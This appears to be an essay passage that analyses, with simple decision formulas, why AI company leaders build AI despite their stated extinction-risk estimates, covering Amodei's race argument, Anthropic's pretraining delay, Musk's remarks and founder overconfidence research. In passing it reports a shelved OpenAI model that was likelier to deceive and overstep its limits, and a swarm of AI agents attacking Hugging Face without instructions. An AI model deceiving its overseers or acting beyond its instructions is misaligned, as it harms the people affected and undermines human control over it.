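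The last row makes it hard to infer a builder's beliefs from its decision to build. A builder who puts its own project's risk of catastrophe at 50% needs almost the same assurance about rivals as one who puts it at 25%. If a rival is certain to build, the size of the upside no longer matters either, and the rule becomes p < r. Someone who put their own project's risk at 90% would still build if they put the rival's at 91%.

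The argument can also apply when the rival is an authoritarian state that is as careful as the builder. Suppose the state would run the same 25% risk, but its success would leave the world slightly worse than it is without AI, with a value of 0.9. The builder should then go ahead if the state is more than about 65% likely to build. Amodei has this kind of outcome in mind when he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so part of his case depends on who would control AI.

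Amodei has some grounds for putting q high. He wrote, in the passage that StanislavKrym quoted, that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic closed, its competitors would hardly need to change their plans.

### Weak points in the argument from rivals

The rule favors building only if the builder's own project is safer than the rival's, or its success would be better for the world. In the example above, stopping is never worse than building when p and r are both 25% and the benefits are the same. The decision therefore depends heavily on how a company judges its competitors. Coxon reported that Anthropic's staff believed no rival would be as responsible. If OpenAI's staff believe the same of their own company, at least one group is wrong, and each has a financial and reputational stake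 in its answer. Mowshowitz noted that Amodei "has to take this position" that careful work can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify his strategy. The position may still be true, but Amodei would have a strong reason to hold it whether or not the evidence was good.

A second weakness is that the rule treats the rivals' behavior as fixed, when the builder can affect it. In the main example, with q at 100%, building lowers the risk by only five percentage points, from 30% to 25%. If the builder's presence makes every company hurry, and this adds six points to the risk of its own project, it would do better to stay out. Amodei concedes part of this when he writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

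Amodei thinks Anthropic makes up for the acceleration by improving how everyone else behaves. His strategy, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is to show that responsible practices are possible and then make competitors want them. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

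This version of the argument compares the industry's total risk with and without Anthropic. Suppose the risk would be 30% without Anthropic, and its example lowers that by four points. Anthropic then makes the world safer if the extra competition adds two points, for a total of 28%, but more dangerous if it adds six, for a total of 32%. Both effects are hard to measure, and a story about recruits is weak evidence that Anthropic's example lowers the risk. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters. He also objects that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence as well as to better safety, that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate", and that it could set an example from second place. Amodei accepts the last point in a footnote, though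 he thinks the effect is weaker for a company that isn't leading.

Competitors can also trap one another. Two companies might each put their own risk at 25% and the other's at 30%, with G at 1.05. Both would prefer that neither built, since that is worth 1 to each of them and building is worth only 0.7875. But each will build if it thinks the other is more than 80% likely to, and each one's decision to build confirms the other's fear. This trap is easier to escape than the prisoner's dilemma to which Jones compared the race, because each company would stop if it could trust the other to stop, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side would go ahead even then.

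The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of them by the latest count, say their companies are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. A builder's response to an agreement to do so would reveal more about their motives than their decision to build does. Someone who builds only because of rivals should welcome a halt that binds everyone, while someone with the same risk estimate and a much larger G should refuse it, because they would find the gamble worth taking even without rivals.

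Amodei supports coordinated limits on the pace of AI progress, but he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first is the argument from rivals, so by his own account he would not stop just because everyone else did.

Amodei adds that if Anthropic came to believe that safe AI was impossible, "we would stop". The arithmetic has no such condition, since it would justify building at a 90% risk whenever the rival's risk is 91%. If Amodei means what he says, Anthropic's decision to keep building shows that he thinks AI can be made safe. But he could believe that and still doubt that the industry will make it safe.

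### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The critics wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories six days after publication.

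*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center also accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, and weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic had revised that policy to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

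Dropping the commitments made Anthropic's conduct weaker evidence of how risky it thinks AI is. If a company continues after promising to pause unless it can show that its safeguards are good enough, it is at least claiming to have met its own standard. Without that promise, it may continue because it thinks its safeguards are adequate, or because it thinks they are inadequate and its rivals would go ahead regardless. Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it lost faith in safety is a weaker substitute, because outsiders can't check what he believes.

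The signatories object to what Anthropic does about its fear, but unlike Baker, they don't claim that the fear is fake. This allowed people with very different risk estimates to sign the same text. They included Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author. An outsider couldn't work out a signatory's p from their signature, just as they couldn't work out Amodei's from his decision to build.

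Much of Amodei's second essay on pacing, published twelve days later, can serve as an answer to the charges. He admitted to many mistakes, but wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. On lobbying, he argued that a federal AI law should set a minimum that states are free to exceed, and should not weaken companies' liability for harm they cause. Mowshowitz strongly agreed on both points. On the company's record, he judged that Anthropic sometimes makes real sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes fails to do the right thing, and sometimes has little choice, for reasons outsiders can't easily see.

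### The six-week delay

The essay also announced a new sacrifice, a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he was prepared to extend the delay if necessary.

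Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using that model in research to make later ones more capable.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leaders are only a few months apart. But in a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, the pretraining delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group's Eli Lifland reported this result in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), though he thought the true delay was slightly longer. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six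 weeks.

Lifland expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up while AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Waiting has a limited effect because researchers can keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly behind the new one.

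These estimates measure only how much time the world gains. Six weeks of security work at Anthropic could be valuable even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. But Lifland doubts that any short delay can make the risk "very small". He thinks that would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate that agreement, and resume only if China is determined to race anyway.

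Häggström, who had criticized Bostrom's model, was even harsher. He had compared Amodei in his first essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 50, when Häggström thinks the driver should stop. After reading the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that his analogy should have used 85 instead of 50.

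### What the delay shows about Amodei's beliefs

A delay shrinks Anthropic's lead and postpones whatever good its next model would do. As with the safety spending in Jones's later paper, whether the delay is worthwhile depends on p multiplied by the share of the risk that the delay removes. A builder who puts the risk at 1% and thinks the delay removes 1/10 of it should therefore accept the same delay as one who puts the risk at 25% and thinks the delay removes 1/250 of it.

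The loss from this delay also seems too small to tell us much. Even if AI will one day prevent all of the world's 170,000 daily deaths, and the delay puts off that day by three days, the result is about 510,000 more deaths, or 0.0064% of the eight billion people alive. The delay saves lives on average if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.0064 percentage points. A builder who put the risk at only 1% would expect the delay to save lives if they thought it removed more than 1/157 of that risk. So the delay is no sign that Amodei's estimate is anywhere near 25%.

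He could even have ordered the delay without worrying much about Anthropic's own AI, because better security for the weights stops rivals and hostile governments from stealing them. A builder who trusted their own company completely and feared everyone else would want that protection, so outsiders may learn as much about r as about p from the delay.

How much a company loses by delaying also depends on its rivals. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic was less worried than before about China catching up, because American companies had made it harder for Chinese ones to train on the outputs of American models. The same commenter noted that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by roughly as much that autumn. If so, the six-week delay took less than six weeks off Anthropic's lead, and Anthropic may have delayed because it had less to lose than before.

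Amodei explained slowing down partly by saying that extra time has become more useful. In September, he wrote that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared working on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he wrote, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. This resembles Bostrom's argument for pausing late, and on its own it would justify a delay even if p had stayed the same or fallen. But Amodei also said that two recent developments had alarmed him. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without instructions to do so. His risk estimate may therefore have risen too, and we can't tell from the delay how much each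 reason changed his mind.

Skeptics asked whether Anthropic had given anything up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the weeks of the delay on the later stages of training anyway. Another was uneasy that the delay would end around the time the new Congress is seated. A third replied that if Anthropic used the announcement as cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably expose it. Anthropic has also begun to give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, which should make a false delay harder to hide.

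The timing counts somewhat against the idea that the delay was a sales pitch, because Anthropic had already raised more than $81 billion, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, when Amodei announced the delay. He could still have hoped to please legislators and recruits, or to win back allies in the safety movement, whose split with the company Nolan (2026) described in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. The company now also has public shareholders. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports that critics expect them to test its commitment to putting safety first. A longer delay despite pressure from those shareholders would be much better evidence that Amodei thinks the danger is serious.

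### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI had shown a different kind of restraint two months earlier, when it canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said its results on tests of alignment were poor. Compared with earlier models, it was likelier to deceive and to overstep its limits while working on a task.

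OpenAI's decision is easier to explain without any fear of extinction than Anthropic's, because OpenAI was responding to a specific defect, while Anthropic postponed a model that didn't yet exist and named no incident. Customers don't want an assistant that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, and a company could reasonably withhold one to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits. The decision shows that OpenAI has some standard for releases and will give up a planned product to meet it. But a standard for one model's behavior is very different from a cutoff for the risk of existential catastrophe, and OpenAI could apply its standard strictly whether its leaders put that risk at 1% or 25%.

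Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI a fair amount of credit, partly because it had recently paused development of other models over similar concerns. But he thought a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Amodei takes a similar view of his own industry and wants the government to be able to block a model's training or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. People who don't profit from building AI would then help decide how much risk is acceptable.

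## Elon Musk and the risk tolerance of company founders

Amodei defends building AI mainly by pointing to its benefits and to his rivals. Elon Musk has given both reasons too, but he has also said he wants to take part, and to be alive to see what happens even if it is bad. For almost a decade before he started his own AI company, xAI, he warned that AI could destroy humanity.

### From warning about AI to building it

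In 2014 Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*). In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, hoping to address AI's existential risks (Fortune, 2026). Musk says he meant OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had a near-monopoly on AI. OpenAI instead sped up the whole field, and some of its staff left to found Anthropic, which he now considers the leader. He told The Economist in July 2026 that this "wasn't really my intention" (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026).

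In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months. That month he also told a Tesla conference that AI "stresses me out" (Pastis, 2023). He launched xAI in July.

Musk's estimates of the risk from AI did not drop after he built xAI, which suggests that he didn't build it because he had stopped believing his warnings. At a conference in March 2024, he said he probably agreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI ending humanity, but that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. In October 2024 he called AI "a significant existential threat", Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported. In September 2026 the US senator Ted Cruz said that Musk had put the risk to him at 10% to 20%, according to Guénet (2026), in *Pour Elon Musk, l'IA a 10 à 20% de chance de détruire*. Cruz was probably recalling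 a conversation on his own podcast in March 2025, so his remark isn't evidence of what Musk thought in September 2026.

It is unclear whether Musk still holds that estimate. When The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked in July 2026 whether he had changed his view, he said only that the risk was "not zero". When she asked again about the 10% to 20% estimate, he talked about the eventual death of the universe. *Маск* (2026), from the Russian business daily Ведомости, reports that he said in December there was always some chance that a natural disaster, a world war or AI would bring humanity to the edge of extinction.

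Musk also told Minton Beddoes that people were unlikely to be in control in ten years, just as chimpanzees would not be in charge of humans. Many researchers would count a permanent loss of control as a catastrophe in itself. Musk evidently doesn't, since he expects it and still thinks abundance for everyone is the most likely result. A listener who equated loss of control with catastrophe would think he puts the probability of catastrophe far higher than he has ever stated.

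### Estimate, upside, rivals and a wish to be present

Musk's remarks since 2024 answer several different questions:

| Date | What Musk said | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | AI has a 10% to 20% chance of ending humanity | his risk estimate |
| March 2024 | The likely good outcome outweighs the bad | the upside |
| June 2025 | AI is coming with or without him, and he would rather take part | the counterfactual, and a wish to take part |
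| July 2025 | He would like to be alive to see it, even if it is bad | a wish to be present |
| July 2026 | People probably shouldn't stop AI even if they could | the upside |
| July 2026 | He would board a rocket with a 10% to 20% chance of killing him | his tolerance for risks to himself |

The upside Musk describes is mostly wealth. In a November 2023 conversation with British prime minister Rishi Sunak, he predicted "a future of abundance where there is no scarcity", though he compared AI to a genie whose wishes can go wrong (Fortune, 2023). By 2026 he expected anyone to be able to have anything they could think of. In Jones's model, a planner with a γ of 2 who expects AI to make everyone infinitely rich without lengthening their lives should accept a risk of at most 7.1%. If Musk believes his own figure, then extra money must lose value more slowly for him than for that planner, or he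 must hope for more than money, or have reasons to build AI besides the upside.

In June 2025, Musk gave other reasons for building AI. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes him as saying that he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to "make Terminator real". He then realized they would arrive with or without him, and decided he would "rather be a participant" than watch. For someone who reasons this way, p cancels out of the decision, as it did for the employee who expected others to build AI without her.

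Unlike Amodei, Musk has sometimes used the argument from rivals without claiming that his own AI would be safer or better for the world. In August 2026 he told staff at Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably become impossible to control, so SpaceX had to build it before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that it can't matter who builds an uncontrollable AI first. This is slightly overstated, because an AI that no one can control could still have the values its makers gave it. When Musk launched xAI, he said he wanted to build an AI so curious that it would find humanity worth keeping. But he would have to show that SpaceX is better than its rivals at choosing an AI's values, and its record is poor. The day before xAI presented its Grok 4 model in July 2025,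 its chatbot had posted attacks on Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler".

At that presentation, Musk said AI would most likely be good for humanity. Even if it wasn't, he said, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). This could be mere curiosity about something he expects to happen anyway, rather than a wish to cause it. But together with his wish to be a participant, it suggests that he values being involved however things turn out.

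That wish can be added to the decision rule. Let v be what a builder gets from taking part regardless of the outcome, on the scale where life without AI is worth 1. With no rivals, the builder goes ahead if

(1 − p)G + v > 1,

so the cutoff is (G + v − 1)/G. With G at 1.05 and no value on taking part, the cutoff is 4.8%. If taking part is worth 0.1, or a tenth of the value of ordinary life, it rises to 14.3%. Two people could agree on how dangerous AI is and on how much good it would do, and choose differently because only one of them would love to be in the room.

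Musk said he sometimes thought that even if there was a button to stop AI, "we probably shouldn't press it", since the most likely outcome was incredible abundance for all. This remark is more informative than the others because the button would stop his rivals too, so competition can't explain his reluctance to press it. If he meant it and still put the risk at 20%, he must value success and the pleasure of taking part enough to accept that chance of losing everything. In an earlier interview with the podcaster Katie Miller, which The Singju Post transcribed, he had said that he had nightmares about AI and would slow it down if he could. Slowing AI is less drastic than stopping it, so he may not have contradicted himself, but he does seem to have become more willing to go on.

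His reason is also weaker than it seems, because a good outcome can be the most likely one and still not justify the gamble. For example, someone who plays Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers will most likely survive.

Minton Beddoes then asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of blowing up and killing him. He said yes. 赵's *马斯克最新访谈* also reported this answer. Taken at face value, it means the highest risk of death he would accept is 10% or more, at least for a journey he badly wants to make. At 55, he also has fewer years to lose than the average person in Bostrom's model. But he risked nothing by giving a quick yes in an interview, and the question concerned only a risk that passengers choose to take.

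At a conference in Los Angeles in September 2026, Musk said people should believe his competitors OpenAI and Anthropic when they call their models extremely dangerous. He then mocked them for citing a 10% chance of wiping out humanity while asking investors how many shares they wanted, according to 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026). SpaceX had sold shares to the public months earlier, and Musk's own published estimate was at least as high as theirs.

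### Sam Altman in 2015

Altman made two statements in 2015, the year he and Musk founded OpenAI, that people still quote as proof that he knew he was building something dangerous. In February he opened a blog post by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In June he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* gives the dates of both statements.

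Altman's February statement isn't a high estimate of p. In the next sentence of the post, he wrote that other threats, such as an engineered virus, are more certain to happen. Yudkowsky and Soares quote that sentence in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, another online supplement to their book. Altman ranked AI above a virus because a virus would probably leave some people alive. He could have written all this while putting the risk from AI at 2%.

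Taken literally, the June statement puts p above 50%. The decision rule counts the value of success only if AI goes well, but the rewards Altman described come before the end of the world and don't depend on avoiding it, so they belong in v. Suppose someone puts the risk at 60% and values success at 1.5. Building is then worth 0.6 plus v, so this person goes ahead only if v is more than 0.4, or two-fifths of the value of a whole life without AI. A few good years at a great company could hardly be worth that much to someone who expected to die at the end of them. It is more likely that Altman was joking, or didn't fully believe what he was saying, than that he had made this trade.

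### Do founders accept more risk, or see less of it?

Company founders have a reputation for loving risk. Musk has encouraged it by saying that he gave SpaceX and Tesla less than a 10% chance of success when he started them. Friends tried to talk him out of the rocket business, and one made him watch videos of rockets exploding. If he remembers his odds correctly, he would be unusual among founders in having seen the danger clearly and gone ahead.

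Most founders are far more optimistic. For *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988), Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. Of these owners, 81% put their odds of success at 7 in 10 or better, and 33% put them at 10 in 10. On average, they gave other businesses like their own odds of roughly 60%. Poorly prepared owners were about as confident as well-prepared ones. Only about half of new American businesses last five years, which means many of these owners underestimated the danger. Those who felt certain of success needed no tolerance for risk to start a business.

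The survey can't show that optimism made these people start businesses, because the researchers questioned them after they had started. People who have just committed themselves to something tend to talk up its prospects. The owners also lost nothing by exaggerating.

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo dealt with both problems in a laboratory experiment, *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). In each round, 12 to 16 people decided separately whether to enter an imaginary market that had room for a fixed number of successful firms, between two and eight. The successful entrants shared $50, with more for those who ranked higher. Every other entrant lost $10, and people who stayed out won and lost nothing. If the market had room for four firms and nine people entered, the five unsuccessful entrants lost $50 in total and the group broke even. If eleven entered, the group lost $20.

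The experiment ranked players by chance in some rounds and by their skill at puzzles or trivia in others, and nobody learned their rank until the end. The same people played both kinds of round for the same prizes and losses. A taste for gambling would lead people to enter the market in both, but overconfidence about their own ability could matter only when the ranking depended on skill. The difference in entry between the two kinds of round therefore measures overconfidence separately from a taste for gambling.

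More people entered when skill decided the ranking than when chance did. In the chance rounds, entrants as a group usually made money, so there was little sign of a general appetite for bad gambles. The gap was widest in sessions where the organizers had told recruits in advance that people good at sports or trivia would earn more. These players had volunteered because they thought they were good, and they forgot that everyone else had too. As a group, they lost money on average in the skill rounds. Camerer and Lovallo also asked the players to predict how many others would enter. Many entered even though they predicted so many entrants that the average one would have to lose money.

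Some of the extra entry could be explained by players enjoying contests of skill, whether or not they expected to win. But that wouldn't easily explain why their forecasts fit so badly with their choices. The result is also relevant to the argument from rivals, since Anthropic's staff believe that no competitor would be as responsible as they are. People at a company that recruits those who care about safety may forget that its competitors recruit some of them too.

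Founders also feel differently about risk than other people do. In *Risk Attitudes and Personality Traits of Entrepreneurs and Venture Team Members* (2019), Sari Pekkala Kerr, William Kerr and Margaret Dalton surveyed people at shared workplaces for young companies, where founders and employees work in similar surroundings, and found that the founders were more tolerant of risk. This is a demanding comparison, because people who take jobs at start-ups have already accepted more risk than most workers. But a survey may not separate tolerance from confidence as cleanly as the experiment does, since people who say they are willing to take risks may partly mean that their risks usually turn out well.

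Founders probably see less risk than other people do and also accept more of it. The evidence that they see less risk is stronger, because Camerer and Lovallo kept the gamble the same and changed only how the winners were determined.

### From business risk to everyone's risk

Willingness to risk business failure does not imply willingness to risk human extinction. Someone could bet a fortune on a rocket company and still refuse to accept a 1% risk to their neighbors' children. A founder whose company fails can start another, and the loss falls mostly on the founder, staff and investors, nearly all of whom agreed to take the chance. Human extinction caused by AI would leave nobody to try again and would kill billions of people who had not agreed to the risk.

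People's attitudes to risk also vary from one part of life to another. Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz (2002) asked people about financial, health, social, ethical and recreational risks, and found that a person who was bold in one area was often cautious in another. Musk's willingness to lose his money on rockets is therefore some evidence of how he treats his own wealth and reputation, but very little evidence of how much risk of human extinction he would accept.

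Founders' overconfidence may carry over from business to AI safety more than their appetite for risk does. A founder who overrates his team's chance of beating its competitors could easily overrate its chance of building AI safely, since both judgments rest on his opinion of the team. None of these studies tested this, however, and Musk would be a poor example of such overconfidence because he claims to have expected his companies to fail.

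### How the work can change the belief

So far the decision rule has assumed that a person forms p before making the decision. George Akerlof and William Dickens described in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982) how the decision could instead produce the belief. This is a stronger alternative to the explanation based on estimate, upside, tolerance and counterfactual than the charge that builders are lying, because builders could be completely sincere.

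Akerlof and Dickens assumed that people care about how their beliefs make them feel, have some control over those beliefs, and tend to keep a belief once they adopt it. In their model, a worker takes a dangerous job before any safety equipment exists. Being afraid every day is unpleasant, so the worker may come to believe the job is safe. Equipment that is well worth its price later becomes available, but a worker who believes the job is safe sees no need to buy it. When choosing what to believe, the worker weighs relief from fear against the harm from not buying the equipment. If the relief is greater, the worker ends up unprotected, and a law that requires the equipment can make workers better off.

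The same reasoning applies especially to AI builders, because one person's false belief about AI has so little effect on that person's own chance of survival. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk of extinction is 20%, and her dread reduces the value of her life by 5%. She could get rid of nearly all of that dread by persuading herself that the risk is tiny, but the mistake would keep her in a job that raises everyone's risk, including her own, by 0.01 percentage points. Counting only her own life, the benefit of the relief is 500 times the harm from the mistake. For a chief executive whose decisions raised the risk by a full percentage point, the benefit would still be five times the harm.

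If builders think this way, an outsider could correctly infer from their conduct that they believe the risk is low, but would be badly mistaken to find that reassuring, since they would believe AI was safe because they were building it. They would also neglect new safety methods for the same reason that the workers didn't buy the equipment.

Altman's public statements since 2015 seem to fit the model's prediction. In 2023 he listed privacy, disinformation and several other concerns for Congress but left out the threat to human existence, which he had once ranked first. That November he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention extinction. But Obsolete accepts that Altman may have changed his mind because of how AI developed, and it also points to other pressures that grew along with OpenAI, from investors, lawyers and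 especially regulators. Those pressures would change what he said even if he was as afraid as ever.

Musk fits the model only in part. His stated estimate of the risk hardly changed for at least a year after he founded xAI, but his feelings about the risk did. He told Minton Beddoes that his "philosophical conclusion" was to look on the bright side, and that his philosophy now was to enjoy the ride. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* remarks that this "conveniently serves his own interests". He seems to have overcome his fear by accepting the danger, without deciding that it was small. In the decision rule's terms, his work may have raised his cutoff instead of lowering his estimate.

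There is also evidence against the model. Marks reported that the most senior people at AI companies tend to be the most worried, although they have had the most time to talk themselves out of worrying. Work can also bias people toward believing that AI is dangerous. An alignment researcher's job matters only if AI is dangerous, so she has a motive to keep believing that.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation

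*Making Sense of the Death Race* gives the fullest account of why people would build something that might kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares combine several explanations, which would affect the decision differently.

Optimism lowers people's estimates of risk. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge, ignores engineers' letters about specific problems with the site, and says the chance of trouble is at most 20%. To them, this sounds like a number people give when they can't deny a risk but don't want to alarm anyone. AI executives' estimates sound the same to them, and they think each executive is attached to some high-level idea that is supposed to make the hard problems go away. Clever people can make this mistake too, and they give the example of Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

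People who get used to a risk become willing to accept more of it, and this can happen without changing their estimate of how large it is. The paper's best example is anesthesia. From the 1950s, it killed between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients, and the rate stayed about the same for more than two decades. Anesthetists knew the rate because they had studied the deaths extensively, but they had grown used to it because it compared well with other medical risks. Simple monitoring standards later cut it to about a hundredth. The comparison with AI is good but limited, because anesthetists could count the deaths they were causing, while AI researchers have grown used to a risk that nobody can measure.

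When people believe something only shallowly, what they say is a poor guide to what they do. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think Altman was picturing his friends and their children dead when he joked about great companies. They suspect that some executives heard arguments for the danger, worried about looking foolish if they ignored them, and made flippant remarks to seem both visionary and relaxed. On this account, Altman's 2015 statements tell us little about the risk estimate that guided his choices.

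Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt one of the most common justifications for building AI. Many AI researchers now say that if they don't build it, China will do it first. They didn't say this when OpenAI began, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect anyone who sincerely feared both the technology and China building it first to at least mention an international treaty. Competition with China could still be a good reason to continue, but it can't explain why researchers started if they adopted that reason later.

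The account's weakness is that it fits almost any evidence. If a builder gives a low estimate, Yudkowsky and Soares can call it optimism, and if he gives a high one and keeps building, they can say he has grown used to it or doesn't really believe it. They also judge the builders against their own near-certainty of disaster, so any lower estimate looks like a mistake to them. Someone who thought the risk was about 10% would find much less in the builders' behavior that needed explaining.

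### Who becomes a builder

Yudkowsky and Soares's last explanation is that founders are self-selected. They think the people who understood the threat didn't start AI companies, so the founders were people who had found some way to convince themselves that everything would be fine. Some people in 2015 thought that aligning superintelligence would be very hard, they write, but "None of them founded OpenAI." Before Altman and Musk founded the company, Yudkowsky and Soares told them that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger.

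Selection of this kind needs no self-deception. But it doesn't have to favor people with low risk estimates. It can also favor people with high cutoffs. Suppose a population divides into four equal groups, and nobody has rivals to worry about:

| Share of people | Risk estimate p | Cutoff p* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 5% | 10% | builds |
| a quarter | 5% | 40% | builds |
| a quarter | 30% | 10% | refrains |
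| a quarter | 30% | 40% | builds |

The average risk estimate is 17.5% in the population and 13.3% among builders. The average cutoff is 25% in the population and 30% among builders. So builders see less danger than other people and accept more of it, though nobody's views have changed. Selection would make builders differ from the population only in their estimates if everyone had a cutoff of 10%, and only in their cutoffs if everyone put the risk at 30%.

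Selection makes the builders' estimates a poor guide to the danger even if people's errors are random. If the true risk in this example is 17.5%, the population is right on average, but the builders as a group are too optimistic. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the one who does is likely to be the one who most underrates the harm or overrates the benefit.

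The people who run the technology industry seem to differ both in how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction and in how bad they think that would be. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI companies train their models on, told a reporter in 2023 that AI was no different from a microwave and that he had never worried about it. He presumably builds because he thinks the probability of extinction is close to zero. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly thinks AI could kill everyone and doesn't much mind, because he sees it as the next step in evolution. He once called Musk a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital forms of life. The decision rule gives human extinction a value of 0, but someone with Page's values would give it a much higher value, and so might build AI however likely he thought extinction was. Musk also builds AI, though he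 was appalled by Page's view.

In the invented population, every builder who puts the risk at 30% has the high cutoff, compared with half of those who put it at 5%, because people who are both worried and cautious have already dropped out. So when a builder openly gives a high estimate, as Musk has, we should suspect that something else in his reasoning is unusual. It might be his tolerance for risk, his hopes for abundance, his certainty that others will build AI anyway, or his wish to be there when it happens, and Musk has at various times claimed all four.

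## Whether bets, markets or questions can isolate a risk estimate

An observer who distrusts what builders say about AI's danger could offer them bets on it. Economists have long measured beliefs this way, on the theory that people are more careful with money than with words. In *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), the game theorist Robert Aumann illustrated a problem with this method using the example of a man offered bets on whether his wife will survive a dangerous operation.

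### A husband's bets on his wife's life

In his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive probabilities from a person's choices. If she would rather have $100 if it rains than $100 if it snows, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. More comparisons can turn this into a number. Suppose a wheel has 100 segments that she considers equally likely. If she would be equally happy with $100 if it rains or $100 if the wheel stops on one of 30 chosen segments, she puts the chance of rain at 30%. Savage proved that if a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, provided that a prize is worth the same to her whatever happens.

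The husband may not meet that condition, because money could mean less to him if his wife dies. Economists call this state-dependent utility. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through several ways the husband might react to her death. Suppose he thinks she has an even chance of surviving:

- If he would enjoy money half as much without her, $100 on her survival is worth twice as much to him as $100 on her death. He bets as if her chance of surviving were two in three.
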